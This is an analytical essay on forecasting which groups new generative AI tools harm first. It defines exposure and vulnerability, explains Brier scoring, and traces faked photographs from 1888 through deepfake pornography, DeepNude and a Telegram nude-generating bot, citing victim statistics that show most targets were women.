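# Forecasting who is harmed first by new generative AI capabilities

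## What it means to be harmed first, and what a forecast of it must say

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on large amounts of existing material. One of its best-known products is the deepfake, a video that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did. In June 2018 the Yale law researcher Rebecca Crootof bet that a deepfake would upset an election campaign somewhere in the world by the end of the year, according to a Wired story excerpted in *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (Political Wire, 2018). The firm Deeptrace counted the deepfakes online in December 2018 and again in July 2019. Both times 96 percent were pornographic, and every pornographic one it found was of a woman, according to *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* (IEEE Spectrum).

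The bet and the count concerned the same technology at nearly the same time, but they indicated different victims. The question is who is harmed first when a new capability comes out, and whether anyone could have predicted it. Harm here means abuse, fraud and injury, not jobs lost to automation. Answering the question requires careful definitions, starting with "first".

### Three meanings of "first"

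First harm is the earliest documented injury, loss or abuse at scale that a newly released capability made possible. "Made possible" excludes harm that people could already cause just as often with older tools. Someone with patience and photo-editing software could paste a face onto a naked body long before deepfakes, so a new image tool causes first harm only where it lets many more people do this, or do it to people nobody had previously bothered to target. "At scale" excludes one-off stunts. A forecaster has to set the threshold, such as ten or a hundred documented cases, before release, because setting it afterwards would let them choose which victims count as first.

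"First" can mean earliest in time, first to suffer in large numbers, or first to get noticed, and these can be different groups. *AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026), an analysis of 167 documented cases from 2019 to 2025, found that victims shifted from companies towards individuals, with a sharp rise in cases after 2022, when generative tools became publicly available. A forecaster who answered "companies" in 2019 would have been right about the earliest victims but wrong about the larger group that followed.

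Whether a harm is noticed depends on who finds out about it. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, collected 134 Reddit posts about cases of synthetic intimate imagery, meaning sexual images or video of a real person made or altered with software without consent. Bystanders started 45.5 percent of the threads, victims 32.1 percent, and perpetrators the rest. In 54 of the posts, the bystander named a current or former partner as the culprit. In a typical post, a woman finds fake nudes of her friends on her boyfriend's phone or laptop, and the friends may never learn of it. A company that loses money to fraud will usually find the loss in its accounts, so corporate victims tend to enter public records sooner. Because a first harm has to be documented to count, the definition includes some of this bias, and the most a forecaster can do is state which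 record the harm should appear in and how late.

### Exposure and vulnerability

Exposure is how likely a harm is to reach a member of a group in a given period. Vulnerability is how badly the harm hurts the people it reaches, and how hard it is for them to recover. Complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, show that the youngest people were more exposed than the oldest but less vulnerable. According to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, people aged 19 and under reported losing money in 51 percent of their complaints, compared with 21 percent for people aged 80 and over. The median loss was $189 for the youngest and $1,650 for the oldest.

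These shares are based on people who complained, not everyone in the age group, so they measure exposure only loosely. Exposure also varies by type of fraud. Fletcher (2025), in *FTC Data Insights*, found the same overall pattern in the 2024 reports, and noted that adults under 60 were much more likely than older adults to report losses to online shopping, investment and job scams. The claim that younger people are more exposed therefore depends on the mix of scams, which a new tool could change.

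The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (2017), in *Exposure*, describes combining the two quantities to estimate risk. A crude version with the FTC figures multiplies the share who lost money by the median loss: about $96 per complaint for the youngest and about $347 for the oldest. The order flips. (A share times a median is not a true average, and it probably understates the older group's losses, since the FTC attributes much of the recent growth in what older adults lose to single losses of over $100,000.)

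Disaster researchers have had longer to separate exposure from vulnerability. In *Determinants of Risk*, a chapter written for the UN's climate panel, Cardona, van Aalst and colleagues (2012) complain that common usage confuses the two. In their example, a household on a floodplain with enough money to adapt its building is exposed but not vulnerable. They also object to calling the elderly, children or women vulnerable without specifying what they are vulnerable to. The same criticism could be made of much writing about AI risk.

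More important for forecasting, they argue that a new hazard tends to reveal existing weaknesses and need not create them, and that some weaknesses, such as poverty or a lack of social support, make things worse whatever the hazard. If this is true of software as well as floods, a forecaster can know a good deal about vulnerability before a tool exists. Exposure is harder to forecast because the tool itself changes it.

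### Targets, users and groups

Target harm is harm to someone whom another person attacks with the tool. The target may never have used it, as when a student's classmate runs her profile picture through an app that generates fake nude images. User harm is harm to the person using the product, such as a man who talks to a chatbot every night until he has stopped seeing his friends. Developers should look for the two in different places, because a company can learn something about its users from their accounts and conversations but may know nothing about targets who never signed up.

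For forecasting purposes, a group is any set of people that someone can define before the harm occurs. Sex, age and occupation are the usual criteria. For target harm, the criteria should also include the victim's relation to the attacker, and for user harm, how long, for what purpose and in what state of mind a person uses the product. The Reddit posts that Le and Döring studied show how much the relation adds. Victims were women in 85.8 percent of the posts and men in 1.5 percent, and the rest did not make it clear. Half of the posts described the perpetrator as a current or former friend or acquaintance of the victim, 27.6 percent as a stranger and 18.7 percent as a present or past partner, with some posts counted in more than one category. A forecast that women would be harmed first would have been correct, but it would have been more useful to specify women whom the attacker knows, because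 a school or employer could then see that some of the danger comes from its own students or staff. The posts are not a random sample of victims, though, and people whom strangers target may be less likely to find out or to write about it.

A forecast can correctly identify the group most likely to be harmed and still be useless for predicting whether a particular member will be. Le and Döring cite a survey across several countries in which 2 percent of participants had been targets or makers of deepfake pornography. Suppose, as an upper bound, that all of them were targets, that 86 percent of them were women, and that women make up half the population. Then about 3.4 percent of women would have been targets. Even though most targets would be women, a prediction that a particular woman would be one would be wrong about 97 times in 100. Group forecasts are useful to people whose decisions affect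 whole groups, such as a developer deciding which safeguard to build before release.

### Why a tool reaches some people before others

Routine activity theory, from criminology, offers an explanation of target harm. In 1979 Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed that a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and no capable guardian, meaning no person or thing present that would have stopped it. They named the theory for people's everyday routines, which bring these three conditions together or keep them apart. In the version Le and Döring use, routines put people at risk by bringing them near offenders or into risky settings, by making them look attractive or exploitable, and by leaving them without protection.

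A new tool can shift all three conditions at once, as face-swapping did. For offenders, it reduced the cost and skill required. The journalist who faked a clip of the politician Ted Cruz for MIT Technology Review's *Fake America Great Again* used free software, but also needed several hours, some skill, and either a computer costing a few thousand dollars or rented processing time. Le and Döring describe later apps that need only a short text or a picture. In between, the number of men who could make such images of a colleague grew, though the number who wanted them probably did not change much. In one of the threads Le and Döring studied, some commenters asked a perpetrator which tool to use, and others supplied instructions.

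Who counts as a suitable target depends on the source material available, meaning the photographs, recordings or text a tool needs to imitate someone. Early deepfakes needed many images of a person, which is consistent with their subjects in 2017 being famous actresses. Once a single photograph is enough, almost anyone with a social media profile is a suitable target, and the attacker can choose someone he has a personal interest in, usually someone he knows.

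A man who makes the picture alone at home faces no guardians. No editor or moderator sees it unless he posts it, and the woman in it cannot object if she does not know it exists. Guardianship can improve, however. *AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* credits targeted regulation in China with lowering exposure to AI-enabled fraud, but 167 documented cases spread over many countries are weak evidence about any one country.

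Steinmetz (2025), in *Routine Activities Theory*, argues that the theory is vague about which routines produce crime and how, and that some of its criteria for a suitable target or a capable guardian risk being circular. If we call someone a suitable target because she was attacked, the theory fits every case and so can't predict who will be harmed. Forecasters can avoid this by defining suitability beforehand in measurable terms, such as how many photographs the tool needs or whether a bank can still recall the payment.

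Cohen and Felson's scheme fits user harm badly, because there is often no offender who chooses a victim. The chatbot has no motive of the kind they had in mind, and the company behind it doesn't want to harm its customers. Guardians, such as a parent or a friend who notices, still help. A forecast should therefore look at who turns to the product, for how long, and what they are going through at the time, much as a doctor would when assessing a drug.

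### What makes a forecast checkable

The journalist at MIT Technology Review wrote that face-swapping was "predictably" first adopted for pornography. Perhaps it was predictable, but the journalist wrote this after it had happened. A harm forecast is a written statement, made before a capability is released, that specifies which groups the capability will harm, how, with what probability and by what date, and gives a source that others can later use to settle whether it was right. Crootof's bet had a date and a measurable test, since the video had to pass two million views before anyone debunked it. It had no probability and specified no group of victims beyond whoever was running for office.

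Choosing the source that will settle a forecast is harder than one might expect. An obvious candidate is an incident database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI systems. The OECD's *Deepfake AI Tools Fuel Surge in Cybercrime and Fraud* (2025), an entry in one such database, separates incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, and lists the kinds of harm and who suffered them. It lists the affected stakeholders as "consumers" and "business". Those categories would settle whether deepfake fraud hurt consumers at all, but not whether women over 60 suffered before students did. A forecaster with the second question has to name another source, or write down in advance how to sort the underlying news stories by age and sex.

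The probability should start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. It is hard to decide which cases are comparable. A forecaster might compare a voice-cloning tool with face-swapping software, with telephone fraud, or with both, and each choice gives a different number. There are also few cases. If a group was the first to suffer in three out of five past launches, the base rate is 60 percent, and one more launch moves it to 50 or 67 percent. A base rate is still a better start than a hunch, because it gives others something definite to dispute.

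### Scoring the forecast

Once the outcome is known, somebody has to grade the forecast, and the usual method comes from the weather service. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. His rule takes each possible outcome, subtracts what happened (1 if that outcome occurred, 0 if not) from the probability the forecaster gave it, squares the difference and adds up the squares:

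score = sum over all outcomes of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete certainty about the wrong outcome scores 2. Brier averaged the scores over a series of forecasts.

In an example with invented figures, a forecaster predicts, before an image tool comes out, which group will account for most of the documented cases a year later. The forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 to women and girls whom the attacker knows, 0.2 to public figures, and 0.1 to anyone else or nobody. If the first outcome occurs, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.14. A rival who gave the same outcomes 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 scores 0.64 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 1.14. Someone who gave each outcome a third would score about 0.67, better than the rival, who put most of the probability on the wrong outcome.

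Overstating confidence also worsens a forecaster's expected score. Suppose the first forecaster believes in 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 but announces certainty in order to look decisive. By their own estimate, they have a 70 percent chance of scoring 0 and a 30 percent chance of scoring 2, for an expected score of 0.6. The honest forecast has a better expected score of 0.46.

Brier also showed how to measure skill. In his example it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would do best by giving rain a probability of 0.3 every time, which scores 0.42. The actual forecasts scored a better 0.19. So a forecaster who knows nothing beyond the base rate should state the base rate, and one who claims to know more should beat that score over a series of cases. A single launch is weak evidence of skill, since a lucky guess and a good method can both score 0.14.

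The score works only if exactly one of the listed outcomes can occur, but groups of people overlap. A 16-year-old girl whose classmate attacks her belongs to one group by age, another by sex and a third by her relation to the attacker. The forecaster can ask which group will have the most cases, as above, with a rule for ties, or ask a yes-or-no question about each group and score each question separately. (For yes-or-no questions, many later writers count only the "yes" side, which halves Brier's figure and gives a scale from 0 to 1.) The formula also ignores how much people suffer, so missing a group that will lose $189 per person worsens the score as much as missing one that will lose $1,650 per person.

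## 1888 to 2016: faked and misused photographs before machine learning

A forecaster in 2016 had no deepfakes to count, because face-swapped video appeared only in 2017. Any base rate for the new tools would have had to come from the history of faked and misused photographs, which went back more than 150 years. One case from 1888 resembles a modern deepfake scandal so closely that it deserves some suspicion.

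### The arrest of Le Grange Brown

George Eastman put the first Kodak camera on sale in 1888. The same year Anthony Comstock, a campaigner against obscenity, had a Brooklyn photographer arrested for selling composite photographs. They showed "the heads of innocent women on the undraped bodies of other females", according to the Brooklyn Daily Eagle, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight*.

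Drawing on newspaper reports, the legal historian Jessica Lake identifies the man as Le Grange Brown, aged 30 (*Disembodied Data and Corporeal Violation*, 2019). According to the police and the Society for the Prevention of Crime, he had photographed hundreds of young society women, cut their heads from the negatives, joined them to the naked bodies of other women and offered the results for sale in local saloons. Brown denied it and said the women had agreed to pose naked. He jumped bail before his trial, fled to Canada and died there the next year, so no court decided who was right.

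A second historian's account makes the case less clear. According to Werbel, in *Lust on Trial*, the plates in Brown's studio included pictures taken from life, several of them showing Brown with a naked or half-dressed woman on his knee. Some of the women hid their faces. Brown had claimed that they were respectable local women, but when Comstock questioned him he said they were "naturally women of loose morals". Werbel calls the surviving evidence scant. The nudes may have been real, fake or a mix of both, and the families of any society women who had posed had reason to prefer the story that the pictures were faked.

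Even if the police were right, the Kodak probably had nothing to do with it, and the shared year is a coincidence. The Kodak sold because customers could mail the whole camera to the factory, which developed and printed the film for them. Brown, by contrast, was a skilled man with expensive equipment. He worked on negatives in a private studio with "all the latest appliances", including microscopists' instruments.

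He did need source material, and the portrait trade supplied it. By 1850 Americans were spending between $8 million and $12 million a year on photographic portraits, according to Lake's *Kodak Camera* (2019). By the 1880s a woman who sat for a portrait usually left a negative at the studio. In 1890 the Ladies' Home Journal warned its readers to find out about a photographer's character before trusting him with negatives, since he could use them for "base purposes". The magazine forecast the harm rather well, identifying the victims, the material and the likely culprit, a man the woman had dealt with herself.

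Cheap cameras also changed who could photograph a stranger. Lake lists cameras disguised as books, pocket watches, neckties and women's purses, and cites an 1889 New York Times article that called "pretty girls" the amateur photographer's "natural prey". By 1905 Eastman's company had sold 1.2 million cameras. Women were certainly more exposed than before, but mostly to unwanted snapshots, which are a different harm from fakes and would need a separate forecast.

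### Portraits sold to advertisers

The misuse that changed the law involved genuine portraits. Advertisers associated women's faces with respectability and thought such faces could sell anything. Commercial modelling did not yet exist, and most people did not want to appear in advertisements, so advertisers bought portraits from photographers without asking the sitters.

First Lady Frances Cleveland could not stop companies from using her picture to sell everything from cosmetics to ashtrays, according to the history site Bunk. In March 1888 an Illinois congressman, John Robert Thomas, responded with "A Bill to Protect Ladies", which would have imposed fines of $500 to $5,000 for using a woman's likeness in advertising without her written consent. Professional photographers campaigned against the bill, and it died in committee.

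Elizabeth Peck, a widow, had her portrait taken in a small Iowa town in 1904. The photographer sold the negatives to Duffy's Pure Malt Whiskey. Newspapers across the country then printed the face of Peck, who was not a nurse and did not drink, beside a testimonial from a nurse who had supposedly drunk the whiskey for years and given it to her patients.

Abigail Roberson's case came a few years earlier. Roberson, a 17-year-old orphan in Rochester, New York, had a portrait taken for her own use and months later saw her face on a bag of flour at a neighbour's house. The flour company and its printer had put the portrait on 25,000 advertisements. According to the historian's account in Gandhi (2026), *A Teen Girl's Stolen Photo Sparked America's First Battle Over Image Rights*, Roberson said the shock had confined her to bed under a doctor's care, and she sued both companies for $15,000.

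Roberson objected to losing control over how her face was used, but libel, usually the only remedy available, did not cover that injury. *Privacy and the Right to One's Image* (Barbas, 2018) explains that a libel had to be false and had to seriously lower the victim's standing in the community. Peck could at least point to false statements about her and argue that people who disapproved of drink would think less of her. Roberson's picture was an accurate and flattering likeness, and nobody thought less of her for appearing on a flour bag.

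Two lower courts let Roberson's claim go ahead anyway. In June 1902 the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reversed them by four votes to three in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co*. Chief Judge Alton Parker held that no right to privacy existed in the common law, the body of rules that judges build up from case to case. He also remarked that others might take the picture as a compliment to her beauty.

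The public was furious, and in 1903 the New York legislature made it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The statute is still in force, and New York's courts recognise no common-law right of privacy beyond it, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). Because the legislature was responding to companies that made money from people's faces, the act did not cover someone who made a humiliating picture for his own enjoyment or shared it with friends for free.

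### Who went to court

Jessica Lake thinks that women who went to court over pictures of their faces and bodies did much to establish the American right to privacy, which most histories trace to an 1890 article by two lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. In her account, the prominent men who argued for privacy were mainly worried about newspapers printing gossip that would damage their reputations. Warren and Brandeis cited the case of one of these women, the Broadway star Marion Manola, who sued after her theatre manager and a photographer secretly took her picture on stage in tights.

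If women brought most of the lawsuits, that is some evidence that they suffered most of the misuse, though it is weaker than it looks. A reviewer for the history forum H-Soz-Kult considered Lake's book sound and praised its use of neglected court files, but thought Lake said too little about how those files came to exist. The reviewer also notes Lake's finding that women could invoke the right to privacy more easily than men when film-makers used their life stories. If the same was true of the portrait cases, some men with equally good complaints may not have sued. One man who did, Paolo Pavesich, won the 1905 Georgia case in which a state supreme court first recognised the right, a fact that Lake finds striking, according to Australian Book Review.

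### Mourners, politicians and famous men

Not every nineteenth-century case supports the conclusion a forecaster might draw from Brown and Roberson, that new picture technology harms women first. William Mumler of Boston began selling "spirit photographs" in 1862, a quarter of a century before Brown's arrest. They showed a living customer beside a translucent ghost, and many customers recognised a dead relative. Sceptics suspected that Mumler was exposing two negatives onto one sheet. New York's marshal charged him with fraud in 1869, and the showman P. T. Barnum testified against him with a faked ghost picture of his own. The judge let Mumler go because the prosecution had not proved trickery.

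It is less clear whether Mumler's customers were victims. Smithsonian magazine's *What the History of 'Spirit Photography' Portends for the Future* interviews the historian Peter Manseau, who thinks many took the pictures seriously but not literally. Mumler's most famous customer was Mary Todd Lincoln, who posed with the "ghost" of her assassinated husband. Manseau says the picture consoled her, and nobody knows whether she believed in it. If this was harm at all, it was user harm, and grief exposed people to it.

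Photographers also faked political pictures before 1888. When a false rumour spread in 1865 that the defeated Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, had tried to escape in petticoats, photographers pasted his head onto a picture of a woman. In the 1870s the Paris portraitist Eugène Appert used actors to stage atrocities of the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government, and then pasted in other people's heads, taken from his studio portraits and from pictures he had shot in prison. The series sold widely and seems to have convinced much of the French public, according to Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023). People who expected political deepfakes therefore had a precedent older than Brown.

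Famous men also lost control of their pictures once cameras became portable, though these pictures were real. Theodore Roosevelt was known to grow impatient when people tried to "Kodak" him. Reginald Vanderbilt horsewhipped a man who, he said, had photographed him without permission. Alton Parker, by 1904 a candidate for president, complained to the Associated Press about being "everlastingly afraid" of photographers. Roberson replied in an open letter that he had no such right to privacy, citing the opinion he had written against her in her own case.

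These men were probably more exposed to unwanted photographs than Roberson was, but they were less vulnerable. A presidential candidate could get his complaint into the newspapers the same week, while Roberson, a teenager with no money or connections, had to sue two companies, and she lost.

Sexual composites returned to print in the 1920s and 1930s, when the New York Evening Graphic illustrated scandals with pictures assembled from staged scenes, actors and stock photographs, and presented them as genuine. So many showed women in sexualised poses that people called the paper the Pornographic. An editor of a photography magazine had written in 1898 that "everybody fakes", but press photographers elsewhere in the trade then argued about what was acceptable until they had built a profession with norms against faking. Those norms could restrain people who cared about their standing as photojournalists,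 but not someone working alone, as most people would later do with editing software.

### Celebrity fakes before 2017

Digital editing made Brown's alleged technique available to anyone with a computer and some patience. The best-described users are fans who made "manips", still images that combine a celebrity's face with a pornographic performer's body. Popova's *Reading out of context* compares these with later deepfakes. The manips it discusses were mostly "slash", a fan term for stories and pictures that pair characters of the same sex, usually two men. The communities that made them were largely women and non-binary people, most of whom identified as queer. Some men also took part, and anecdotal evidence suggests that most of them were not straight.

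The makers also signaled in several ways that the pictures were fiction. They added costumes, bruises and new backgrounds so that viewers would see the character from the film or series and not the actor, and they sometimes attached a short story or put the character's name in the title. An actor might still feel violated, but Popova sets that question aside to study what the pictures meant to the people who made and shared them.

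This is thin evidence about sexual fakes in general. For manips, Popova relied on other people's research, including 2013 surveys of fan-fiction readers and writers. Such surveys can show who belonged to a community but not how many pictures it made. Faked nudes of actresses also circulated online outside these communities in those years. Without a count of both kinds, it is impossible to know which was more common or how often the subjects found out.

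Real photographs gave a better clue to demand. In 2014 somebody stole private nude photographs from celebrities' cloud storage accounts and released them online. Most of the victims were women. The episode showed that people would look at sexual pictures of famous women even without the women's consent. A forecaster could reasonably have expected the same audience to accept fakes, although some of the stolen pictures' appeal was that they were real.

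### A direction without a rate

By the end of his career, Comstock had burned 3,984,063 obscene pictures and 16,900 photographic plates, according to Picard's *To Popularize the Nude in Art* (2002). Nobody seems to have recorded how many of them showed a woman who had never posed. Eastman's sales figures give some idea of how many people had cameras, but calculating a rate also requires the number of victims. The only estimate in Brown's case, "hundreds" of women, came from the people prosecuting him.

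Hindsight is also a problem, because many of the precedents are well known today as a result of writers looking for precursors to the deepfake after 2017 and picking the ones that resembled it. They would have left out a new printing process that nobody used to humiliate women. A forecaster in 2016 could have read the newspapers of 1888, but would have had little reason to start with the case of the drunk photographer in Brooklyn rather than the pictures of Jefferson Davis in petticoats.

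With those reservations, sexual fakes of women recur in the record as pictures become cheaper to make and copy, though no single case shows that the lower cost was the cause. Fakes of politicians also recur, but they usually had a public purpose and needed an audience, whereas a sexual fake could satisfy the person who made it. A forecaster in 2016 therefore had a reason to expect more sexual fakes once anyone could make a convincing fake at home.

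Suppose forecasters before 2016 had been asked whether women depicted in sexual fakes would make up most of the victims of the next tool. A probability of 0.9 would have earned a Brier score of 0.02 if the answer was yes and 1.62 if it was no, while a probability of 0.5 would have earned 0.5 either way. The previous century and a half gave forecasters no basis for deciding how far above 0.5 to go, so they could only have guessed.

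## 2017 to 2020: face-swapped video, expected in elections and used against women

On 2 November 2017, a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" opened a forum of the same name, where members used machine learning to put famous women's faces into pornographic videos. Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) recount this in *The State of Deepfakes*, the full report of Deeptrace's count. He had found his first audience in an older forum, whose members pasted celebrities' faces onto still photographs of porn performers. Samantha Cole, the journalist who first reported on him that December, writes in an essay for Vice that others quickly took up his method. By mid-January 2018 they had built an application that made the method much easier to use. Reddit closed the forum on 7 February.

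Cole asked the man whether his hobby might someday hurt people, and he answered that any technology can. Deepfakes had already hurt people. A minor YouTube celebrity, close to tears, told Cole she had learned of her deepfake from her viewers, middle-schoolers who wanted to know whether it was really her. Each video also used the body of another woman, a porn performer, who had not agreed to it either. Deeptrace's later count recorded only the people whose faces appeared, so the best-known statistics on deepfakes leave out the performers.

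### Hundreds of pictures of one face

The first method used a neural network, a program that adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its output resembles the examples it receives. The examples were pictures of one woman's face. After enough training, the program could redraw that face in each frame of an existing video, matching the performer's angle and expression. It did this well only for angles, expressions and lighting that the pictures covered. When the performer turned her head to an angle missing from the pictures, the result tended to blur or twist. Cole saw many such failures, which members posted so that others could learn from them.

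To make a face-swapped video, users needed hundreds of varied pictures of the same person. An actress's films contain hours of well-lit footage of her, and anyone can take frames from them. The philosopher Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, gives this as the reason film stars were favoured subjects. Fame also made actresses likely targets because strangers on a forum will trade videos of a woman they all recognise.

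Some men wanted to make videos of women they knew, but a shortage of pictures held them back. A 2018 advisory on partner abuse includes two cases. One Reddit user hoped to make a pornographic video of his ex-girlfriend but had no high-quality video of her, only "lots of good photos". A user of the chat platform Discord said he had made a "pretty good" video of a girl from his high school with about 380 photos from her Instagram and Facebook accounts. These cases suggest that women who were not public figures were already at some risk if they had posted enough pictures and someone was willing to make the effort.

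### What the forecasters of 2018 expected

The month Reddit closed the forum, 26 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a long report on how people might abuse AI that existed or seemed plausible within five years. They foresaw realistic fake videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks. They gave the Reddit videos one paragraph, which mentions "adult videos" but not the women in them. They treated the videos as an early sign that people might stop believing what they see, and praised the websites that had cracked down.

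The harm to those women could have been predicted from the report's general reasoning. The report argued that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, which would lead to more attackers, more frequent attacks and a wider range of targets. Sexual fakes were an existing attack, dating back at least to the 1920s. But the report defined malicious use as practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. A man who makes a video for his own pleasure, and would rather the woman never found out, hardly fits that definition. Forecasters who start from attackers' intentions can therefore miss people who are harmed without anyone particularly wanting to hurt them.

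Crootof, one of the 26, had bet the researcher Tim Hwang that a political deepfake would reach two million views by the end of 2018. No deepfake is known to have met the terms, so Hwang won. After the American midterm elections in November, InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* found no credible evidence that deepfakes had had any impact. People did argue that month about a doctored video of the CNN reporter Jim Acosta at a White House news conference, but someone had made it by speeding up real footage.

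Crootof was roughly right about how many people would watch a fake video of a politician, but wrong to expect that it would take a deepfake to attract them. In May 2019 a video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, drew 2.2 million views on one Facebook page within 48 hours. Someone had slowed down her speech so that she sounded drunk, which takes no machine learning.

The Daily Beast later offered an explanation for the absence of political deepfakes. Governments could have paid impersonators to fake recordings at any time since the invention of recorded sound. If they seldom did, a cheaper method would not change their behaviour much. The fall in cost mattered a great deal to the men on Reddit, who strongly wanted something they could not previously make or afford. To predict whom a cheaper tool will hurt, a forecaster should therefore ask which attackers could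 not afford the earlier methods.

Most other political forecasts of the time could not be proved wrong, because they had no deadline. InformationWeek wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before deepfakes influenced an election, and Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and another of the 26, told Deeptrace in 2019 that it was "only a matter of time" before someone tried to use them that way. Crootof lost because she had named a date, and people learned more from her forecast than from the others.

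### Forecasts that mentioned women

*Deep Fakes*, by the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019), gave the fullest list of possible harms, covering both sexual abuse and politics. They noted that the closed Reddit forum had drawn more than 100,000 users, and wrote that most victims of fake sex videos would in all likelihood be female. They argued from base rates, since cyberstalking and the posting of real intimate pictures without consent also fall mainly on women. One survey they cite, from 2017, found women 1.7 times as likely as men to have had such pictures posted or to have been threatened with this. With equal numbers of men and women, that would make women about 63 percent of victims. Women did turn out to be the majority in deepfake pornography, but their share was far higher than this base rate implied.

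The prediction was also rather safe, because Chesney and Citron posted their draft in July 2018, when the Reddit videos were already notorious, and the published version cites articles from 2019. They did not say whether sexual or political fakes would do the most damage, which was harder to predict. They spent about five pages on harm to individuals and organisations and about ten on harm to society, the latter under nine headings, including elections and national security. In their election scenario, somebody releases a fake early enough for it to spread but too late for the candidate to rebut it. They thought such attacks were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later".

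How much writers discuss a harm is a poor measure of how likely they think it is. A single stolen election would affect millions of people, so a reasonable person can worry about it while expecting thousands of sexual fakes first. Few writers in 2018 separated how bad a harm would be from how soon it would come, so readers could easily mistake a warning about the worst harm for a prediction of what would happen first.

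Others focused on women from the start. Lancaster University's *Call for technology providers to take action on AI non-consensual ‘deepfake pornography’* (2018) appeared in early May, a month before news of the bet. Cole had warned that anyone could become a victim of deepfake pornography. The most useful forecast was probably the advisory that Adam Dodge and Erica Johnstone wrote in 2018 for survivors of domestic violence. According to Chesney and Citron, Dodge and Johnstone warned that abusive partners and stalkers were likely to use fake sex videos against their victims. They specified the victim's relationship to the attacker, which hardly anyone else did, but apparently gave no probability or date.

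One of the first known uses of fake video to attack a woman outside entertainment was both sexual and political. In spring 2018, people who wanted to discredit the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spread a fake sex video of her. She thought they meant to label her "promiscuous" and "immoral". A forecaster who treated sexual and political fakes as separate categories would have had trouble classifying this case.

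### Deeptrace's count

Deeptrace, a company that sold deepfake-detection software, counted the deepfake videos it could find online in June and July 2019. It found 14,678, up from 7,964 the previous December. Websites devoted to deepfake pornography hosted 13,254 of them and mainstream pornography sites hosted another 802, leaving about 620 of all other kinds. The oldest of the dedicated sites dated from February 2018, the month Reddit closed its deepfakes forum.

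The company analysed 7,144 of the videos on five pornographic sites and fewer than 500 on 14 YouTube channels to find out whom they showed, according to Vice. Every subject on the pornographic sites was a woman. Ninety-nine percent worked in entertainment, and a quarter were South Korean pop singers. On YouTube, where the videos were not pornographic, 61 percent of the subjects were men and 12 percent were politicians. If each YouTube video showed one person, at most about 60 showed politicians, and many of those were probably jokes.

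There were far fewer victims than videos. Ajder and colleagues mention hundreds of female celebrities, and the ten women they found most often each appeared in more than a hundred videos. Visitors had watched the videos on the four largest sites more than 134 million times.

The finding that nearly all the women were entertainers is less reliable than it looks. Deeptrace's staff took names from video titles and looked up each person's job in Wikidata, a public database that mostly covers well-known people, so a private woman would have no entry. A man who had made a video of his ex-girlfriend might also leave her name out of the title or never post the video on a public site. The finding that all the subjects were women is more reliable, since anyone can check it by watching the videos. However, Henry Ajder, who led the work, admitted to IEEE Spectrum that his team had searched mainly in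 English and largely skipped the dark web, the part of the internet that ordinary search engines do not reach.

The method could also have missed political fakes, because the staff looked at YouTube channels that specialised in deepfakes and searched other video sites for the word "deepfake". A person trying to fool voters would not use that label. Still, a fake that fooled many voters would probably have been discovered some other way, and Deeptrace looked for such cases. It advised on two, in Gabon and Malaysia, and the experts found no sign of manipulation in either.

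Gabon's government released a New Year's address by President Ali Bongo, who had been out of sight for months after a stroke. He looked odd, opponents called the video a deepfake, and about a week later soldiers who cited the address attempted a coup. In Malaysia a video appeared to show a cabinet minister having sex with another man, which is a crime there, and the minister's supporters dismissed it as a deepfake. So the first serious political trouble connected with deepfakes came from people's belief that a video was fake. Chesney and Citron had foreseen this and called it the "liar's dividend", meaning that liars gain when the public knows anyone can fake evidence.

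### One photograph

While Deeptrace's staff were still counting, a new kind of application called DeepNude went on sale on 23 June 2019. It turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude, using one picture and taking 30 seconds.

DeepNude's developers had trained it in advance on pictures of many other women, so it could generate a plausible naked body for a woman in a new photograph without further training. Face-swapping had required hundreds of pictures of each victim, so most victims were famous. DeepNude's training pictures showed only women, and the program did not work on men. The developers had therefore determined that the victims would be women before they had any customers, and anyone who read their description of the product could have forecast this.

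Money was already not much of an obstacle, since face-swapping services charged as little as $2.99 a video. But one service that Deeptrace examined in 2019 asked for 250 photographs of the target and two days of processing, while DeepNude needed fewer than ten photographs.

The developers withdrew DeepNude within days, after an article by Cole brought more traffic than their servers could handle. They said "the world is not ready for DeepNude", then sold it to an anonymous buyer for $30,000. Their sales listing claimed 95,464 active users in June, a figure they had an incentive to inflate. Other people soon shared copies.

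On 11 July 2019, 18 days after the launch, somebody started a bot on the messaging service Telegram that probably ran a version of the same software. Users sent it a photograph from a phone and got back a fake nude for free. Deeptrace, by then renamed Sensity, studied the bot the following year. Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli (2020) estimated in *Automating Image Abuse* that users had publicly shared fake nudes of about 104,852 women by the end of July 2020. This figure is the number of pictures in two channels, so it double-counts any woman who appears twice. It also leaves out pictures that users kept to themselves or sent only to friends, which Sensity thought was the larger error. A few of the targets appeared to be underage. After Sensity made its findings public, the Italian data protection authority opened an investigation of Telegram, according to Patrini's summary of the report, also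 titled *Automating Image Abuse*.

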